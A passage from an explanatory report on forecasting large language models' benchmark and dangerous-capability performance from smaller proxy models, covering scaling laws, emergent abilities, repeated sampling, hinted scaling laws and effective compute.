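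The forecasts were within 2 percentage points for both targets on four benchmarks, including MMLU, and were off by about 4 points on average across all eight. That is good for such a long extrapolation, but the average covers only tasks that Bhagia and colleagues already expected to be fairly predictable. They had excluded two other benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because loss and accuracy were noisier on them.

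The largest misses were on ARC-Challenge, where the relative error was about 17%. The predicted loss was too high, which made the predicted accuracy too low. Underestimating accuracy is the worse error for a safety forecast, because the developer would prepare for a weaker model than the one it gets.

The proxy results partly indicated which forecasts would be unreliable. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much a small model's loss on each task fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. Forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter target were usually worse on tasks where the loss fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.82. A developer could make the same check before starting the large run, with almost no extra effort.

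The best recent result is a forecast of loss alone. In 2026, Will Held and the Marin Community, a group that publishes its models and training records, released a ladder called Delphi. Its largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained with 10²³ FLOP. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller models, the team registered its forecast in advance and predicted the largest model's final loss within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than that model's training run. In the invented example, a 0.2% error would be 0.004 in loss and would change the forecast accuracy by less than one point.

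Registering a forecast in advance matters because a forecaster who already knows the result can keep adjusting the fit until it matches. Most published scaling results were produced after the larger models had been trained, so readers can't rule this out.

Task scores in the same ladder were much less predictable. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted an ordinary scaling law directly to the Delphi models' accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The largest model scored 25.9%, and the fit missed this by 12 percentage points even when it included models with a tenth of the largest one's compute.

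The Delphi team's own method for forecasting benchmark scores first predicts the probability that a model assigns to correct answers, then converts it into a score with a sigmoid fitted to an outside pool of models. This combines a ladder with the observational approach of Ruan and colleagues. The outside pool can include models that are much better at the task than the small Delphi models, which score near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP even while their probabilities improve smoothly.

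### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Krajewski and colleagues think the detour through loss does more harm than good. In their view, the errors of the first step get larger in the second, as they do in the invented example. They propose a direct law for accuracy *Q*:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

*A* and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. As compute grows, the right-hand side approaches zero and accuracy approaches 100%. For multiple-choice tests, the scores are first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. The guessing score is estimated by training ten tiny models.

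They tested this on 12 benchmarks with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct law had an average relative error of 1.96%, compared with 6.35% for the two-step method with a sigmoid. Their average errors in accuracy were 1.5 and 4.7 percentage points. Elsewhere the paper gives an average error of 4.72% for the same direct law, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

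Bhagia and colleagues got the opposite result, missing by more than 30 percentage points on average when they predicted accuracy from parameters and tokens in a single step. The two groups used different formulas, and Krajewski and colleagues excluded any run that scored less than 5 points above guessing because such scores were too noisy. The two groups also extrapolated over very different distances. Extrapolating by at most 6.7 times is much easier than by 80 or 200 times, and the direct law's good results all come from the shorter distance.

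The developer in the invented example has to extrapolate by a factor of 100. Two of its three proxies score below 5%, so the exclusion rule would leave only one, which is too few to fit a two-parameter curve. The direct law seems most useful when a developer has already trained models that do the task moderately well and plans a modest increase in compute.

Krajewski and colleagues also extended their law to repeated attempts, which matter for misuse because an attacker can often try again. On programming benchmarks, they measured the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries and fitted

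$$\ln(-\ln Q) = c_0 + c_1\ln C + c_2\ln k + c_3\ln C\,\ln k$$

The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts depend on training compute. The fit used results with up to 32 attempts, and its predictions for results with more compute or more attempts were off by an average of 2.8 points. Models with more compute gained more from each increase in *k*, so a developer that gave its proxies one attempt per problem could underestimate what a user who tries repeatedly would get from the planned model, and the underestimate would grow with scale.

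### Why loss is easier to extrapolate

Loss changes whenever the probability of the correct answer changes, while a benchmark usually records only right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 20% and a wrong option 50%, and further training moves these to 35% and 45%. The loss on the correct answer falls by 0.56, a large improvement, but the model still chooses the wrong option, so its score stays the same. A slightly larger improvement would have led it to choose the correct option.

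A benchmark score adds up many of these sudden changes, which occur at different scales for different questions. As Krajewski and colleagues note, the shape of the overall curve therefore depends on which questions the benchmark contains. General loss is an average over far more tokens than any benchmark has questions, so chance variation mostly cancels out. Pretraining also minimizes general loss directly, whereas it improves a model's ability to answer chemistry questions only as a side effect.

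Even a perfect forecast of the loss wouldn't remove the uncertainty about accuracy. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested sigmoids of the kind used in the second step on 66 tasks, using each model's true loss instead of a predicted one. The sigmoids' accuracy predictions were still off by an average of 3.56 percentage points. Their errors were about four times as large on model families left out of the fit as on new runs of models included in it.

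However, a model's loss on a particular task is harder to predict than its overall loss. The Delphi team's error of 0.2% was for overall loss. Bhagia and colleagues predicted the loss on the correct answers to particular benchmarks, and their average errors were 5.2% for the smaller target model and 6.6% for the larger one. For the larger model, the error on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, was 18.5%. Task loss is more closely related to the task than overall loss is, but overall loss was still the better choice for several of the noisier benchmarks in their comparison.

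Researchers disagree about how closely task performance follows general loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study whose models had followed smooth trends in loss. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved in the smooth, predictable way that a simple scaling law assumes. As loss improved, scores on the other 28 got worse, changed direction, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend, or rose abruptly.

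This is serious evidence against assuming that a task will be predictable, but 39% isn't the success rate of two-step forecasts, because Lourie and colleagues measured how closely each task followed a simple curve in the existing data, not how far each extrapolation missed. They also counted abrupt take-offs as irregular because a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate. The two-step method is meant to fit a sigmoid, so it might handle some of those tasks if the proxies covered enough of the curve.

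Their other results are harder to explain away. They compared models trained on two collections of web text and plotted accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, against loss. Both groups followed the same curve when they measured loss on ordinary web text, but one group seemed much more accurate at the same loss when they measured it on program code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which group looked better.

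Small differences in how researchers set up a benchmark also mattered. CommonsenseQA accuracy changed direction as models grew in one study and rose cleanly in another, and the studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one of the studies, apparently because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. A developer therefore can't safely rely on someone else's finding that a task is predictable, and has to plot the trend for its own series of models.

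A ladder avoids part of this problem because all its models are trained on the same kind of data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. If that holds, loss is a reasonable guide to capabilities within one developer's ladder, but the developer still has to work out which capabilities correspond to a given loss.

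Loss is a poor guide to how models from different developers compare in capability. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on general web text. This ranking had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the models' ranking on difficult mathematics, science and programming benchmarks.

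Patel and colleagues therefore looked for a better intermediate measure. They gave each model an expert's written solution and measured the model's loss, how often the expert's token was among the model's top few choices, and how uncertain the model was at each token. They then averaged these measures in ways that gave more weight to certain tokens, such as rare ones. A weighted combination raised the average correlation to 0.81 on benchmarks not used in the fit.

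This approach could work better than task loss for dangerous capabilities. Many of them require long solutions rather than multiple-choice answers, and a model that can't yet produce a solution may still predict many of the expert's steps. But someone has to write or generate those solutions, and a solution for a real attack would be sensitive material. Ranking models correctly is also easier than predicting how high one of them will score.

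### Tuning the small models

The accuracy of a ladder's forecast also depends on how well its small runs are set up. Before training a model, the developer chooses its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how much each step of training changes the parameters). If they are chosen badly, the model ends up with a higher loss than it could have reached, and its point on the scaling curve is in the wrong place.

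In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues investigated why scaling laws from small models have a poor reputation. They fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. With 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each scale, they could see no scaling law. With 16, they couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, they could see a law, but it extrapolated badly. They got an accurate law only with 256. Hyperparameter tuning mattered more than anything else they varied, including how they counted parameters.

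Larger models are easier to tune. The share of the combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. So if a developer puts equal effort into tuning every run, its smallest models will tend to be furthest from their best achievable loss.

Poor tuning of the smallest proxy can make the planned model look weaker than it will be. Suppose that, with better tuning, the 10²⁰ FLOP proxy in the example could have reached a loss of 2.66 instead of 2.70, while the other two were already well tuned. The higher loss exaggerates the improvement from the first proxy to the second, so the next improvement looks small by comparison and the curve appears to flatten out. An exact fit to the corrected losses would give a loss of about 1.88 and an accuracy of 76% at 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 1.94 and 65% from the original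 losses.

The example probably exaggerates the danger for a large developer, whose proxies would be much bigger than 4 million parameters and so less sensitive. A developer can also avoid searching again at every size. The Delphi team used a formula to adjust the learning rate as training runs got longer, and its close forecast suggests this worked well.

But extrapolation can still be inaccurate after tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors even when the small models follow a scaling law. They put more trust in qualitative conclusions, such as which of two architectures will work better at a large scale, but a safety forecast needs a number.

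### Updating the forecast during the run

Once training of the planned model begins, its early checkpoints can also help forecast its later performance. Hu and colleagues, who tested sigmoids on 66 tasks, trained a small neural network to make such forecasts, using the recorded histories of 144 training runs by other researchers. The network predicts a model's accuracy later in a run from the accuracies the model has reached so far and the probabilities it gives to about 256,000 individual tokens of text.

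After seeing the first 20% of a run, this network predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The sigmoids' average error was 3.56 points, even though they had the true losses of the later checkpoints and the network didn't. When Hu and colleagues left out the token probabilities or replaced them with their average, the predictions got worse. This supports their explanation that averaging discards useful information, because two models can reach the same loss by being good at different things.

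The network also gives a range for each prediction. Its 80% intervals contained the actual result 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. Few of the other methods have tested intervals. Krajewski and colleagues, for example, report average errors and list calibrated intervals as future work.

Patel and colleagues tried something similar with their measures of how a model predicts expert solutions. They extrapolated from early checkpoints to points with 18 times as much compute, and their forecasts had about half the error of those based on loss or compute.

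Neither method can help a developer decide whether to start the run. In the invented example, 20% of the planned run is 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 20 times the compute of the largest proxy. By then the developer has a model much stronger than anything in its ladder, and may need to protect it. The early checkpoints are still useful because they can show that the original forecast was too low while there is time to prepare more safeguards before the run ends. Hu and colleagues trained their network on histories from models with at most about a billion parameters and tested it on models with up to 12 billion, so it isn't known how well the network would work on a frontier model.

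## Forecasting tasks that the small models cannot do

Small proxies usually score zero or close to it on dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a defended network. A forecaster can fit a sigmoid to a row of zeros, but one that rises steeply at the next tenfold increase in compute fits as well as one that stays flat through a further thousandfold increase.

The resulting errors can be large. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. The fit predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score almost 100%, but it scored 12%.

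### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so extrapolating the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. The paper collects dozens of examples. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply in the same way at about 10²³ FLOP, so the scale at which an ability appears depends on the model family as well as the task.

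Some prompting techniques also work only in larger models. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps improved its answers to mathematical word problems only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. An elicitation technique that doesn't help the proxies may therefore still help the planned model.

One of their examples shows how easily people misread a score at chance level. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be responsible, and proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. Google later trained PaLM, which had broadly the same design, with about eight times as much compute, and it scored well above chance. GPT-3's failure was therefore at least partly due to a lack of scale.

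### How much all-or-nothing scoring explains

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. The probability that a model gets each token right rises smoothly with scale, but many benchmarks give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model must complete ten steps to finish a task, and succeeds at each one independently with probability *p*, it finishes the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

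| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A rise from 50% to 70% at each step adds less than three points to the overall score, while a rise from 80% to 95% takes it from about 11% to 60%. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think the ability had appeared suddenly. Schaeffer and his colleagues found the same pattern in addition problems. According to Quanta Magazine, larger models got more of the digits right, so the ability looked gradual when the researchers scored individual digits.

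Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They accepted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, they found that loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models that scored near chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete because it didn't account for sudden improvement in the quality of the intermediate steps, or for similar jumps on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get exactly right. The falling loss also didn't indicate the scale at which scores would begin to rise.

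Choosing among options is also all-or-nothing, which weakens the objection about classification. However, some jumps seem to persist when the metric changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, reports that training runs differing only in their random seed can split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. The average over many seeds may rise gradually, but a developer usually trains its planned model once and could get either result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

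This dispute has limited bearing on safety forecasts. An attacker needs the whole task to work, so the all-or-nothing score is often the right one to forecast, even if it makes progress look abrupt. Partial credit helps only if the forecaster can convert it back into success at the whole task, and the conversion magnifies small errors. In the ten-step example, predicting 93% success per step when the true rate is 95% gives a forecast of 48% for the whole task instead of 60%. The steps of a real attack also differ in difficulty, and a model that always fails at one of them fails at the task, however high its average score is.

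Schaeffer and other researchers described a further problem with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Whether a model answers correctly depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the right option 40% answers correctly if the other 60% is spread evenly over three wrong options, but not if one of them gets 45%. To predict the score, a forecaster who had predicted the 40% perfectly would still have to predict how probability moves among particular wrong options as models grow, which is much less regular.

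### Sampling until the model succeeds

A score of zero may only mean that the evaluators stopped too early. If a model solves each problem once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 200 problems with one attempt each has an 82% chance of giving a score of exactly zero. Shengding Hu, Xin Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, propose a method called PassUntil that keeps sampling. For each problem, the evaluator generates answers one at a time, checks each, and stops after *r* correct ones. If that takes *K* attempts, the estimated chance of success is

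$$PU = \frac{r}{K}$$

This can distinguish a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts from one that succeeds once in 10,000, so the forecaster has a trend to fit. To save compute, the researchers set *r* as low as 1 or 2, which makes the estimate for any single problem rough. With *r* = 1, a lucky early success can greatly inflate the estimate. If the true rate is 0.1%, the estimates will average about 0.7%.

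PassUntil needs an automatic way to check answers, and it doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where a model with no ability will soon guess correctly. The larger difficulty is cost, which is inversely proportional to the success rate. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to break into, costs about $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At a success rate of one in 1,000, each success would cost about $3 million to $5 million on average. Small proxies are much cheaper to run, but their success rates may be far lower than one in 1,000.

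Extra attempts can also change which model looks better. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult questions from many fields. They ranked the models twice, first by average score and then by the share of questions each solved at least once in *k* attempts. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.62 between the two rankings at five attempts and 0.05 at 50.

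### Fine-tuning the small models

Another approach is to fine-tune the small models on the task until some of them can do it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. They fine-tuned models on different amounts of task data and fitted a curve, which they call an emergence law, to predict the scale at which the ability would appear in models given only a few examples in the prompt.

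They tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, where large open models already did better than chance. Using only small models, they could in some cases accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That is useful when the planned model is a modest step up from its proxies. But the developer in the invented example has to extrapolate by a factor of 100, and a method that works only in some cases is weak support for a decision about safeguards. The method is also limited to predicting when a model will begin to do better than chance, and a capability threshold may be well above that point.

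### Easier related tasks

A forecaster can also replace the hard task with easier ones that small models can already do. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs*, tried this for tool use, such as calling other programs, measured with the T-Eval benchmark. They took the results of 17 pairs of models, each a chat model and its base model, and searched 42 ordinary benchmarks for ones that ranked the models in much the same order as T-Eval did.

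They then checked that small models' scores on these benchmarks weren't mostly noise. They trained three models on the same text in different orders and five more on different texts. If a benchmark's scores varied much more among the five than among the three, its scores reflected the training data and not just chance. They weighted each benchmark based on both checks and combined six of them into a single score.

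The final test used early checkpoints from five training runs to predict how the finished models would rank on T-Eval after fine-tuning. The combined score put one of the ten pairs in the wrong order, while perplexity, a measure based on loss, got four wrong. Two other versions of the method got two and four pairs wrong, so with only five models the combined score's advantage could easily be luck. One of the six benchmarks, CMMLU, contributed little because every small model scored between 24% and 27% on it, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

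The method gives a ranking, not a score, so it could suggest which of two training recipes will produce the better tool user, but not whether either model will cross a threshold. Relying on easier tasks also carries a more general risk, because a dangerous task may be hard due to one skill that none of the easier tasks requires. A model could then improve at all the easier tasks without getting any closer to doing the dangerous one.

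### Scoring expert solutions

*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called rBridge. Like Patel and colleagues' method, it scores a model on how well it predicts a worked solution. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of the paper's 1-billion-parameter model tended to fall during training, while larger models trained on the same data improved steadily. A forecaster who relied on the small model's accuracy would have predicted the wrong direction.

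For rBridge, a frontier model first writes out its reasoning for each problem. The small model then reads this text, and the evaluator computes

$$\text{score}_i = -w_i \ln p_i$$

for each token *i*. Here *pᵢ* is the probability that the small model gives to the token, and *wᵢ* is the frontier model's own confidence in it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight is meant to make the steps of the argument count for more than formatting.

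Koh and colleagues compared the small model with a 13-billion-parameter one at matching points in training. They fitted a curve at some of these points to predict the larger model's accuracy from the small model's score, then tested it on the others. Across six benchmarks, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 3.7 when they used the small model's own accuracy. The weights contributed little, since using the frontier model's reasoning without them gave an error of 1.5. Using loss on the benchmarks' own reference answers gave an error of 5.2, apparently because some of those answers differ too much from the text that small models learn from.

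They also tried fine-tuning the small model's checkpoints, following Snell and colleagues. On the four benchmarks with reported results, this raised the average error from 4.4 to 5.1 points, which suggests that fine-tuned scores aren't much use on their own. They didn't fit an emergence law, so this isn't a direct test of Snell and colleagues' full method.

rBridge requires someone to have already trained the larger model, because its curve is fitted to that model's results. Koh and colleagues came closer to a real forecast when they fitted the relation between a 1-billion- and a 7-billion-parameter model on one dataset and applied it to another. They predicted that the second 7-billion-parameter model would score 8.2% on GSM8K and 54% on CommonsenseQA, and it scored 8.3% and 45%. This method would help a developer that changes its training data but keeps its model the same size. However,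 these results don't show that the same curve would hold for a model larger than any the developer has built.

Patel and colleagues' forecast over an 18-fold range of compute has a different limitation. It followed a single 7-billion-parameter model, from the first 80,000 steps of its training to step 1.4 million. Forecasts from their expert-based measure had an average error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. But they tested it on ten relatively easy benchmarks, such as HellaSwag, and it was the most accurate on only five. On harder reasoning benchmarks, they extrapolated the measure but didn't use it to forecast accuracy.

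Some evidence also suggests that the probability of a solution is not a reliable measure on its own. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked models with near-zero scores by their loss on reference solutions. The agreement with the true ranking, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 (no better than chance) on HLE. Patel and colleagues found that rBridge ranked 18 reasoning models from different families slightly worse than loss on ordinary web text did. Such measures probably work best within one family, where models differ in fewer ways.

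### Hinted scaling laws

Van Adrichem and colleagues keep the original task and scoring rule but help the model by a controlled amount. They call this amount the hint level, *H*, and *H* = 0 is the original benchmark. They tested three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the beginning of a correct solution in the prompt. At *H* = 0.4, the model sees the first 40%.
- Masking shows the model a solution with randomly chosen words hidden. At *H* = 0.4, it sees 40% of the words.
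- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence the choice of every token.

For truncation and masking, the researchers remove the final answer so that the model can't simply copy it. Logit mixing works with the raw scores that a language model gives to all possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Machine-learning researchers call these scores logits, though they aren't the log-odds of success for which the word is used elsewhere here. If *z* stands for a model's raw scores, the mixed scores are

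$$s_H = z_{\text{model}} + H\,z_{\text{teacher}}$$

At *H* = 0 the model works alone, and as *H* grows the teacher takes over. In the Delphi ladder experiments, the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the full solution in its prompt.

Hints reveal differences between models that all score near zero without them. Without hints, Delphi models below about 10²² FLOP score near zero on GSM8K. When the models can see half the words of a solution, every one from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upward scores above 7%. Accuracy rises smoothly with the hint level, and a stronger hint has much the same effect as a larger model.

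This allows a forecast even when the small models can't solve any of the problems unaided. For example, suppose a 10¹⁹ FLOP model scores 26% when shown four-sixths of the solution, and a 10²⁰ FLOP model gets the same score when shown three-sixths. Seeing another sixth of the solution then has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. If that exchange rate holds, a model with no hint needs three more tenfold increases to score 26%, so the forecast is 26% at 10²³ FLOP.

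In practice, van Adrichem and colleagues fit one formula to all the small models at all hint levels:

$$\text{accuracy}(C,H) = \max\big(F,\; B + (A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

In this formula, *C* is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. *A* and *B* are the upper and lower limits of the sigmoid, and *F* is a floor at which accuracy can stay until it starts to rise. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the number of tenfold increases in compute equivalent to one unit of hint. To forecast the planned model's accuracy, the developer enters its compute and sets *H* to 0.

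With logit mixing, a fit to Delphi models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP predicted the 10²³ FLOP model's GSM8K accuracy of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. A standard sigmoid fitted to the same models' unaided scores was 13 points too low, hardly worse than the 12-point error, mentioned earlier, of a fit that included models of up to 10²² FLOP. When the researchers fitted the standard sigmoid to just the three smallest models, its prediction was too high, which is unsurprising for a curve that depends on tiny differences between near-zero scores.

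Truncation and masking need no teacher, so the researchers could test them on more families. They averaged the two methods' forecasts and compared them with the standard law's on the Delphi ladder and on released Qwen and Gemma models. The averaged forecast had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard law, and was more accurate in 17 of 19 comparisons. In the Qwen2.5 case where the standard law was off by 88 points, the averaged forecast was off by 3.

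On the Delphi ladder, masking alone gave forecasts that were much too low beyond a tenfold extrapolation, and truncation alone gave forecasts that were much too high. The average did well because these errors offset each other, but they may not on another task. Truncation also did little to help the weakest models. Delphi models below 10²² FLOP scored at most 12% even when given the whole solution except its final answer.

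Logit mixing was more accurate on this ladder, with an average error of 3.3 points across nine different sets of small models. To get this result, the researchers trained extra copies of the small models with different random seeds and averaged their scores. With only the original copy at each level of compute, the average error rose to 10.2 points. A developer using the method should therefore plan several runs at each size, which takes little compute because the runs are small.

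A hint also has to reveal differences between models. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered a hint that simply hands over the correct answer with probability *H*. If a model's unaided accuracy is *Q*, its score becomes

$$H + (1-H)\,Q$$

Two models that both score zero without help now both score exactly *H*, however different their abilities are, so the easier benchmark gives the forecaster no new information. A partial solution is more useful because the model must still understand it and finish the work.

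Logit mixing can give smaller models a stronger hint than larger ones at the same hint level. In the Qwen2.5 family, smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones because they were less confident, so the teacher's token scores outweighed theirs more often. Rescaling the teacher's token scores reduced the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose this fix after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME. The teacher must also divide text into the same tokens as the small models, which rules out many possible teachers.

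The need for solutions is a more serious limit on safety forecasts. Truncation and masking require a correct worked solution to every problem, and logit mixing requires a teacher that is already good at the task. GSM8K comes with solutions, but the researchers had frontier models write them for AIME and HLE. They used only 176 of HLE's 2,500 questions, partly because they kept a question only if they could generate a correct solution. A benchmark built this way leaves out the problems no existing model can solve, where a planned frontier model might do something new. Human experts could write solutions to some of those problems, but at a much higher cost.

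The evidence also comes mostly from mathematics and exam questions, and Delphi is the only true ladder among the families tested. Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't try the method on safety evaluations or on agents doing long tasks. They suggest that a hint for an agent could replay part of a successful run and let the model continue from there. For a cyberattack, that might mean starting the model inside a network that someone else has already entered. If getting in is the hardest part, the hinted scores would barely measure that difficulty, and a forecast based on them could be too high.

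## How the planned model differs from its proxies

A forecast from a model ladder, with or without hints, predicts what a model could do if the developer trained it like the small models but with more compute. Developers rarely build that model, because between the ladder and the planned run they collect better data, redesign the network and lengthen post-training. After release, users give the model more computation per answer and better tools. Nearly all of these changes make the model more capable than forecast, but by very different amounts, and a developer can measure only some of the effects in advance.

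### Data and architecture

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of better data and better model design. They took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined factor of about 44, or slightly less than a doubling every year.

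A developer can't simply apply such factors to a frontier model. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less at large scale. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits when developers remove poor text, while a large one can learn from almost anything useful. Heavy filtering also leaves so little text that a large run has to repeat it many times, which makes the model worse.

A new architecture, unlike new data, may help large models more than small ones. Much research on model design has made larger runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting it into the available memory, and an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't measure that benefit. A forecaster who tests both kinds of change on small proxies is therefore likely to overestimate the benefit of new data and underestimate the benefit of a new architecture.

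### Effective compute

Forecasters usually combine these improvements into one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = m\,C, \qquad m = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(P)}{C_{\text{new}}(P)}$$

*C* is the compute the developer actually uses. *C*ₒₗ𝒹(*P*) and *C*ₙₑ𝓌(*P*) are the amounts that the old and new recipes need to reach performance *P*. If the new recipe needs a third of the compute, *m* is 3, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new recipe is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old one. Patel and Han's doubts about scale amount to saying that *m* can change with the size of the run and with the performance chosen for the comparison.

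Estimates of how fast *m* grows differ widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012, a gain of almost three times a year. Epoch AI, the research group where several of them worked, has used a figure of about three. In December 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team argued that the rate might be as high as 60 times a year.

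The two figures partly measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at pretraining loss. The higher estimate measures how quickly developers need less compute to match an ability that some model already has, and it uses the benchmark scores of finished models, which include gains from post-training. Developers who are catching up can also train on the outputs of the model they want to match, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. For a planned frontier model, 60 is probably too high, although three may be too low because it leaves out post-training.

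The difference changes what people mean by a model "ten times larger" than its predecessor. For example, the developer might train the new model a year after the old one.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after a tenfold increase in FLOP | FLOP needed for a tenfold increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 30 times the predecessor's | 3.3 times the predecessor's |
| 60 times | 600 times the predecessor's | One-sixth of the predecessor's |

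On the logarithmic scale that scaling laws use, the first model is about 1.5 orders of magnitude above its predecessor and the second about 2.8. In the invented example, the forecast of 65% accuracy at 10²⁴ FLOP was for an unchanged recipe. If the developer added a year of improvements after training its ladder, a threefold gain would lower the expected loss from 1.94 to 1.90 and raise the accuracy to 73%, while a sixtyfold gain would lower the loss to 1.83 and raise the accuracy to 85%. A developer can narrow this range by retraining a few small models with the new recipe, which gives much better evidence about its own *m* than any industry average.

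Forecasting from training compute alone can even rank models in the wrong order. Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train the weaker GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model.

According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has since disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and many used far less. The revoked Executive Order 14110 would have required developers to report a model to the US government at 10²⁶ FLOP.

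### OpenAI's loss series

Loss has an advantage over compute here because it reflects better data and algorithms as well as bigger runs. Until late 2026, outsiders knew very little about how loss had changed from one frontier model to the next. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the first long series of loss figures. It covers the company's base models (models before post-training) from GPT-3.5 onward.

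Pachocki reports log-perplexity, another name for loss, on a held-out sample of OpenAI's internal code. Code is fairly predictable, so the numbers are low. A log-perplexity of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 to choosing among about 2.1. He links particular levels of log-perplexity to particular abilities.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
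|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI later trained into its reasoning models |
| Below 0.80 | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A recent model he doesn't name | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Further major abilities, as yet unknown |

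In the fourth row's case, OpenAI had tested its models on unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that important results began to arrive one after another once it switched to the model at 0.76. He thinks pretraining research could see a similar rush of discoveries as early as 2027. Pretraining would then produce models that are better at pretraining research.

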